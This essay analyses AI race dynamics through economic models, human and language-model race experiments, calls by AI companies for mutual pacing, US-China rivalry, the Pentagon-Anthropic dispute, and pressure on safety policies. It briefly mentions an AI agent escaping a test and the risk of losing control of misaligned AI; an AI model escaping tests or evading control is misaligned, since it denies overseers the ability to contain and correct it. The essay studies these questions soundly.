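At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. Two months later they published a second model, in which companies can slow down and speed up again.

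*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents that second model, in which two companies can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. As long as the leading company's AI is no further along than safety research, there is no risk. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both companies' profits for good. The companies can race at top speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety research does.

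The outcome depends on how the danger compares with what speed earns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year at top speed raises a company's own profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 6%, and that safety research moves at half the top speed. A company that races instead of pacing makes an extra half-year of progress every year. If both race, each one's profits grow about 2% a year faster than if both pace (half of 10% minus 6%). If only one slows down, it gives up about 5% a year (half of 10%). With a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

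| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | What self-interested companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing only |
| 2% to 5% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% | Pacing only |

In the middle case, both companies would prefer that they both pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. They could be racing only because each expects the other to race, in which case a government might only need to change these expectations. If the yearly risk is below 2%, however, companies have no reason to pace even together, though the public might consider a yearly risk of 1% far too high.

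Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because companies have to slow down less to match it. If safety moved at 90% of top speed, the two limits would fall to 0.4% and 1%. Pacing also depends on how far AI is ahead of safety at the start. If the gap is large, a leader may prefer to keep racing, since it would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up and would face the danger while it waited.

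Companies must also be able to see each other's progress, including models they use only internally. If safety moves at half speed and rivals learn of a company's progress six months late, a company that secretly raced could build a lead worth three months of top-speed work before anyone reacted. In the middle case, pacing may collapse if the delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Evaluators' access to internal models could therefore help slow a race as well as find dangerous behaviour.

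In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, where a company that stops can't start again, transparency has a less simple effect. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both companies may race until disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how likely each company thinks its rival is to stop for good reasons. With very little trust, companies always race to disaster. With a moderate amount, faster news can at first make things worse, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping early becomes safe again only when news travels faster still.

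### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster companies would move if they competed than if they followed a common rule. In the model, three companies pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A company that reaches the end of the period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three hope to earn.

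Gan compares how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative risk before it seems worthwhile. Under a common rule designed to maximise the companies' joint profits, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough, because waiting costs 0.25% of future earnings a month. A racing company counts only the third of the risk that falls on itself, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75 points. The possibility of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, bringing the total to about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

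| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each spends 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | About 16 months | 54% |
| One company slows to the common rule's pace alone | 35% at each rival | About 20 months at the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
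| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Several of these figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, then adjusted the value of arriving early until the model produced that share. The 18-month race is therefore an input to the model, which calculates how long the same takeoff would last under a common rule if the assumptions were right.

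The results depend heavily on how much a head start is worth. In the main version, a company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. If a head start mattered half as much, racing companies would spend only 8% of their computing power on research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth in frontier AI.

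A lower estimate of the danger weakens the case for a long delay but doesn't remove it. When Gan assumes that racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces the chance to about 4%. The share of the extra risk that he attributes to the contest for the prize falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over two ways of calculating it. He attributes the rest to each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others. The two problems make each other worse, and the companies would race far less if they faced only one of them.

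The 69 months is not necessarily the best pace for society. Under the rule, companies would almost stop improving their models for years, and customers and patients would miss out on the benefits. Gan leaves out those benefits, which suggests the rule is too slow for society, but also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone except the companies, which suggests it is too fast.

One company's restraint achieves only about 27% of what a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. UChicago News reports a more optimistic view, that competitors should slow down too if one company makes a convincing commitment to safety. In Gan's model, how rivals respond depends on the size of the prize. If it is small compared with what every company earns anyway, rivals may even speed up when one company slows down slightly.

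The White House Accord requires audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. In the model, if every company raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about 21 percentage points. Companies respond to this change by also moving more computing power into research, which shortens the takeoff by about two months. Without that response, the chance of catastrophe would fall further. The response arises partly because serving customers earns nothing in the model, so companies can put the remaining 75% of their computing power into research. Real developers need revenue from customers, so they would probably speed up less.

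### People and language models in a race game

These models calculate what self-interested companies would do, but people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants act as two companies developing a technology. The experiment builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which companies that skip safety procedures save money and move faster but risk a setback of their own.

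In every round, each of the two players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned slightly more points. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

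The 338 people in the analysis chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. The share was 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10% and 56% in each of the other two groups. In the group with a maximum risk of 90%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe at the average rate had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices in the race. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high when the other player had just chosen it.

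The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind seemed more inclined to choose Unsafe, but the result depended on what they had done in the previous round and on which other factors the analysis included. It was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis.

The experiment also can't show that competition made people act less safely, because every participant had a competitor. To test that, researchers would need a group that played alone or for a smaller prize. Earlier contest experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, come closer to testing this. Participants often took more risks when their chance of winning was low or when the winner got a larger share of the reward, though the effect varied with the rules and the participants.

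A game played for £2 can show that ordinary people tend to take risks when a competitor does if the rules reward speed, but not how an executive would behave with lawyers, a board and a public reputation to consider. Losing £2 may also be too little to make anyone careful. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas the central feature of catastrophic risk is that it harms others too. If one player's risk could ruin both, people might be more careful out of concern for the other player, or less careful because the other player's risks would endanger them anyway.

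In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' Unsafe rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in 33% of rounds, almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Telling a model to play as a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points.

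The models may not have understood the game. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. In games with three to five players, two OpenAI models did not become steadily less safe as the number of players grew, but the payoffs also changed, so this is a poor test of whether crowded races are riskier. Results differed so much between models and instructions that a researcher could get almost any answer about AI races by choosing which model to simulate them with.

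### Where the premise could fail

In the two-company game, a company benefits from going fast because this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80% when its rival is careful. If going fast raised that chance to anything below about 61%, being careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The premise therefore depends on how much of an advantage a company gains by neglecting safety.

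Skipping some kinds of safety work may give a company little advantage, or even put it at a disadvantage, because customers prefer reliable products and a company that loses control of its agents may have to stop work for weeks. In those cases, competition can encourage safety. But customers can't tell whether a developer has spent enough on tests for a rare form of deception, or whether someone could steal the model's weights. Competition is therefore most likely to weaken the precautions that matter most for catastrophic risk.

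A company with a comfortable lead could also slow down without falling behind. Anthropic promises two delays in its policy, and one of them depends on such a lead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader can use its whole lead for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, a leader may stop and let its rival catch up if it expects both to pace afterwards. But leads in AI are hard to measure when the strongest models are secret, and a leader that underestimates its lead will hurry needlessly.

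Adding competitors does not always speed up development. Economists have long found that competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it, because companies expect to gain less from it. In one version of Gan's model, in which each additional company adds its own danger, companies may slow down as their number grows. The total risk still rises in the cases he calculated, because more companies are developing dangerous systems.

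Openness could remove the reason to race altogether. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and selectively, so they could still gain a lead, and foreign competitors could use the findings too. Gan considers only catastrophes from misaligned AI, and openness might reduce that risk while making misuse easier.

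If companies publish how capable their models are but not how to build them, the reward for arriving first remains, and competitors can respond when one of them speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's second model suggests that this helps companies coordinate their pace, while Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in 2016 that it can increase the danger. The results differ because competitors in the 2016 model choose their safety level only once, so a company can use what it knows about a rival's position to decide how much safety to cut, but not to reward the rival's restraint later. Real companies make such choices repeatedly, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's newer result as long as no company expects one breakthrough to decide the race.

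### Companies that ask for mutual limits

Employees and leaders of the competing companies increasingly describe the race in the same terms as the models. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 of them published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The number of signatories later grew to 1,386.

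The statement's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which they concede do not yet exist. They do not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They want to be able to slow down later, with an outside party to confirm that everyone else has slowed down too.

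In September, Amodei went further and called for the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could move past each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

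Any such agreement needs a measure of progress that companies can't easily manipulate. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities in other ways, so the race might continue in a form that the agreement did not measure.

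The companies concede much of the premise when they ask for mutual limits. A company that could slow down without losing anything important would not need to wait for its competitors. These requests are weaker evidence that the companies' leaders put the public first. In the two-company game, even a company that cares only about profit would support a common rule, because it would earn 45 instead of 25. Bueno de Mesquita similarly says in UChicago News that companies may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

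Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz suspect another motive, and have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. A limit on the most capable models could do this if it also stopped newcomers from catching up, or if only large companies could afford to prove compliance. But if it held back only the leaders, it could help smaller developers catch up. The details of a rule are therefore better evidence of its purpose than large companies' support for it.

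A company also gives up little by asking for a rule while none exists, and it can use the request as an excuse to keep racing. It could make its support for a rule more convincing without slowing down alone, either by opening its internal models to inspection before its competitors do or by accepting a specific limit that would take effect once they accepted it too.

American companies may also need legal protection before they can agree to slow down, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan distinguishes limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, which are harder to defend, but he does not consider an exemption from that law harmless. Legislation with speed limits, such as Amodei proposed on 30 November, would make a private agreement unnecessary, but developers beyond the reach of American law could keep racing while the companies it covered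 slowed down.

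## The premise that rival states cannot afford to wait

A government can make every company within its borders slow down, but not companies in a rival country. If it fears that the rival will use the delay to get ahead, it may decide that caution at home would weaken its security, which gives it its own reason to let the race between companies continue.

### What Washington and Beijing say

President Trump wrote in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and repeated that he would not slow AI down. He also pointed to the civil or criminal liability that companies could face for unsafe products, according to Mills (2026) in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find the same emphasis on winning in earlier policy. The administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers"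 to winning, and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But American policy has not been consistent, because the government has also let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a country set on winning above all else would be unlikely to do.

China's government described AI as a new focus of international competition in its 2017 national plan, which aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also calls for laws and safety rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, warning that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep the technology to themselves. Both governments' positions suit their interests, since open competition benefits the country in the lead while shared rules benefit the one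 behind.

Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race was constructed almost entirely by people and organisations associated with the US. China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most capable model. But a secret Chinese programme would leave no clear public sign either.

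### Why a shared disaster might not deter anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the severity of a potential disaster makes no difference to whether two countries stop racing, even if the disaster would ruin both.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is worth 100 to the first country to launch it and nothing to the other. Launching costs 10 and carries a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each country 1,000. The country that launches expects to gain 90 (90% of 100), pay 10 and lose 100 (10% of 1,000), for a total of −20. If it waits, its rival launches with the same 10% risk, so it expects −100. A disaster ten times as bad makes both results much worse but leaves the difference between them unchanged:

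| Cost of a disaster to each country | Launch first | Wait while the rival launches | Advantage of launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −20 | −100 | 80 |
| 10,000 | −920 | −1,000 | 80 |

If the system has value V, costs I to launch and is safe with probability π, and a disaster does each country damage D, launching is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I and waiting is worth −(1 − π)D. The term with D is the same in both, so it cancels. Tan calls the range of values in which countries launch despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". The range widens as D grows. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason the country has to wait.

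The result rests on the assumption that the rival will certainly launch. If neither country launched, both would get zero, which is better than −20. Waiting is better if the chance that the rival launches is below 20% in the first row of the table, or below 92% in the second. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal once a country thinks its rival might hold back.

Tan also considers a country that believes its own safety work is better than its rival's. If it puts the risk of disaster at 10% for its own launch and 20% for the rival's, its loss from waiting in the first row is 200 instead of 100. Under these estimates, a worse disaster makes it more eager to launch first. If both countries believe this about themselves, their fear of catastrophe speeds up the race.

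One remedy is a treaty that guarantees the loser a share of the system's value. In the first row, a 45% share would make waiting slightly better than launching. Such a treaty would work only if each country trusted the winner to hand over the loser's share, but by then the winner might be too powerful for anyone to enforce the treaty.

### When restraint can hold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by cutting back on safety. If either accelerates, both face the added risk.

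Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of being first. With equal chances, each country expects 60. Accelerating alone raises this to 84, a gain of 24. If the added risk costs each country less than 24, both accelerate whatever the other does, as in the two-company race. If it costs 30, each country's payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
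|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to the normal pace | 60 | 6 |
| Country accelerates | 54 | 30 |

In RAND's model, a country does best by showing restraint if it expects its rival to do so, and by accelerating if it expects its rival to accelerate. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are therefore both stable. Tan's model instead describes a race in which each country already takes its rival's launch for granted. In both models, a country should race against a rival that is certain to race.

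Even that conclusion depends on the assumption in RAND's model that one accelerating country creates all the added risk, so a second adds none. If the second country's acceleration added more than another 24 to the risk each faces, that country would do better to keep to the normal pace even while its rival raced. The model also assumes that both governments agree on the size of the risk. If only one of them thinks it is above 24, the other will accelerate anyway.

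If the game is repeated, the threat of retaliation can keep rival states restrained, as it can with companies. The threat is most effective when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

### What each country knows about the other

Better information about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states that each give up some performance when they put more effort into safety. If both know how capable the other is, they may compete less because they see that they are far apart, or cut safety to get ahead because they see that they are nearly level.

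Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the paper's main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65% chance of winning. If luck matters more, so that the same lead gives a lower chance, public knowledge is safer. In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the state with the highest performance always wins, which helps explain why they found openness dangerous. In both models, each state chooses its safety level only once.

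The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States quickly built up its own force. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, but it still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 shows that publicity can also speed up a race. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet success became public, and then launched its own satellite four months later.

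### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government treated Anthropic's limits on the use of its model, Claude, as a security risk. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two.

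The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

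The government's main argument was that elected leaders should decide how the military fights within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time for any exception to its limits, which could be dangerous in combat.

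Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also presented evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. In court, it argued that the Pentagon could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

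The courts have disagreed. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the government made two designations under different laws, so the company had to challenge them separately. In California, a judge temporarily blocked one in March and ruled against it on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that it had backed away from its claim that the company had secret access to deployed models. The day after the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating and told Anthropic that "we are very close here".

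An appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, the court said that one company's financial losses mattered less than the military's control over its AI supply "during an active military conflict". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

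The dispute gives other developers a reason to accept the government's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so a company that keeps its limits can lose the work to one without them. But the case is weaker evidence that fear of China makes governments oppose safety measures. The government's stated reasons were about controlling its own military tools, and the California judge found a political motive. The limits also applied to how the military used Claude, not to tests or safeguards before release. Security fears can also make governments more cautious, as when officials used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic take down two models.

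### Whether a lead would decide anything

Tan's model assumes that the winner takes everything. People who expect this usually have an intelligence explosion in mind, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that a short lead becomes unbeatable. Such a system might locate a rival's nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these efforts even if the attacker had superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal the advantage. New ideas also have to go through procurement and production, which would give the rival more time.

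If the loser can copy or buy much of what the winner builds, states have less reason to race. In the RAND example, raising the value of second place from 20 to 60 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 24 to 12. Restraint would then be stable even if the danger were much lower. Nobody has observed the kind of lead that Tan's model assumes, but governments may race because they believe such a lead is possible.

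### Whether a rival would slow down, and how anyone would know

Even if China is not racing now, it might not match an American slowdown, because a country that is behind could use its rival's pause to catch up. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to join a race if the idea of one takes hold.

An agreement would need inspection, and AI systems are harder to count than missiles. Inspectors could monitor the many advanced chips that large training runs require, and independent auditors could examine the developers. But more efficient algorithms would make inspection less effective. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 90,000 chips today and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. The run would need 10,000 chips after two years and about 370 after five, which would be far easier to hide. Inspection might therefore delay dangerous training runs by several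 years without making a permanent ban enforceable.

Inspections could also fail when they matter most. Tan expects countries to relax if inspectors confirm that a rival is years from a launch, but a country that learns its rival is about to launch might rush out an unsafe system first. Governments would also have to let foreigners inspect some of their most sensitive facilities. Joint safety research requires less trust, and Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail.

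### Restraint in earlier technologies

Rival states have limited dangerous technologies before, but under conditions that only partly match those of AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed not to build them, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this partly by how far behind some countries were. Although Argentina and Brazil, for example, had the technical ability to build a bomb, they were too far behind to win a race. The United States and China may be much closer to each other in AI.

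The Biological Weapons Convention bound rivals of similar strength, but biological weapons can infect the side that uses them, so the rivals lost less by giving them up. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept a secret programme in closed cities, and a leak from one of its laboratories caused a deadly anthrax outbreak. The treaty had no inspection system that could have exposed the programme. The superpowers later limited their nuclear arsenals, but only after each had enough weapons to deter the other. An AI agreement would have to come before either side felt that secure.

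During the Second World War, by contrast, fear of Germany drove American work on the atomic bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable and went ahead with the test. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to act, later said he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Better information would have shown that the danger the United States was racing against was small.

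### Staying ahead or refusing to race

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because it could use part of a healthy lead to make its systems safe, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. If it stopped, he argued, a less careful or more authoritarian state might build advanced AI first and make its rule permanent.

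Rendall and colleagues reply that racing is itself dangerous because the United States might lose, its rival might start a war to avoid falling behind, or both might lose control of AI. A war could begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe. The White House Accord somewhat weakens that charge, but it does not commit the country to giving up any of its lead.

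Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if the leader knows how large its lead is and is willing to use it. A country nine months ahead could pause for six months to work on safety and stay ahead, but if its true lead were three months, the same pause would leave it three months behind. A government that fears this mistake will keep postponing the pause, and its rival will see only that it is still racing.

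Rivalry gives governments little reason to neglect precautions such as securing model weights and keeping agents within their instructions, because these are as useful to a state as to a company. It gives them a much stronger reason to resist long pauses, limits on computing power and delays to the most capable systems.

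## The premise that pressure changes decisions inside organisations

Companies and governments have reasons to hurry, but those reasons matter only if they influence the people who design tests, write policies and approve releases. That influence is hard to judge from outside, because an organisation that changes a decision under pressure can look just like one that changes it after learning something new.

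Suppose the water company used to test its shut-off valve every month and now tests it every six months. The managers may know this is more dangerous but want to save money. They may sincerely believe, after ten years without a leak, that the valve hardly ever fails. Or the engineers may have found that monthly tests were wearing the valve out. People in the town see only that the company tests less often.

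| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Managers knowingly trade safety for speed or money | Memos or testimony showing that they privately thought the risk was higher than they said |
| Managers sincerely come to see less danger | Their estimate falls without new data, and assessors with no stake in the answer put it higher |
| Engineers replace a badly designed rule | They objected before the rule became expensive, and the new rule does the same job better |

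Pressure can influence a company's decision to change a rule even when the rule was bad, since the company might fix only the bad rules that cost it money. One sign of this would be close decisions that always favour the company. If honest mistakes were equally likely in either direction, ten unrelated close decisions would all favour the company only about once in 1,000 times.

### How careful people come to accept more danger

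The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint that rubber rings should have sealed. All seven crew members died. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records and interviews to reconstruct what engineers had believed before each earlier flight. They had seen damage to the rings as early as 1981. The design did not allow for this damage, but the shuttle had come back safely, so they analysed it, judged it acceptable and flew again. Each decision became the baseline for the next. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. But this is a single case that ended in disaster, so we can't tell from it how often the same habit does no harm.

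People also tend to neglect rare events when they learn about them from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Some read the odds, while others learned by pressing buttons that produced sample outcomes. About a third of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who sampled. Most took few samples, and someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

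AI developers also learn partly from a short run of experience. Even if each release carried a 1% chance of disaster, a company would have a 67% chance of getting through 40 releases without one.

People often treat a near miss as a success, when it ought to correct this false confidence. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people, including NASA staff, to rate a manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission went smoothly in one, failed in another and survived by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly. OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face break-in, but that near miss had an outside victim and became public. When an agent escapes from a test and does nothing harmful, its developers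 can more easily conclude that their precautions worked.

Assessors who depend on the companies they assess also tend to report more favourable results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the plants in the experiment, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

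The Gujarat finding is the most relevant of the four to AI policy because it comes from a randomised experiment on real companies. Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. AI auditors may have even more room to please a client, because the risk from a model is partly a matter of judgement, while pollution can be measured.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

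Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the best-documented revision history of any safety framework, because Anthropic lists the changes in each version. These are some of them:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allowed six months of post-training improvements between full evaluations, up from three | Frequent deadlines left too little time to improve the tests |
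| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Abilities do not come grouped in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders | The main threats did not depend on employees stealing a model |
| February 2026 | Turned its stricter safeguards into recommendations for the industry, dropped its general promise to pause, and added risk reports and public safety goals | A company that paused alone could leave less careful developers in front |
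| April 2026 | Said it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Described the statement on pausing as mostly a clarification |
| May 2026 | Extended its threshold for novel weapons to those about as harmful as COVID-19, not only far worse ones | To match the threat it worried about more closely |

Most of the changes Anthropic made to its promises before 2026 gave it more freedom, while some of the later ones added constraints. But the promises it removed were mostly more demanding than the ones it added.

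The timing of the May 2025 change looks suspicious because Anthropic began applying the security standard that same month. The company did give a specific reason: the standard was meant for models that might help novices make known weapons, and it thought a jailbreak available to many users was more likely to lead to that harm than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff disagreed about what the standard required, and says that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. That protection may have been unnecessary, but Anthropic also had an incentive to reach that conclusion because it could not have put the protection in place by the deadline.

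An Anthropic executive cited competition as a reason for the February 2026 rewrite of the company's policy, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reports. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for governments to act. Its other reasons were that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic concedes in the policy that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

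Karnofsky thinks the rewrite mainly fixed design flaws. The old policy would have required Anthropic to slow down or pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He thinks that would have badly damaged the company and done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

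This is unusually good evidence for the premise, because it comes from someone who defends the company and had no obvious reason to invent the pressure. It also supports his claim that the rule was badly designed, since punishing a company for finding danger discourages it from finding any.

Other facts support the design explanation too. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began reporting on some models that only its own staff used. Researchers at GovAI disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

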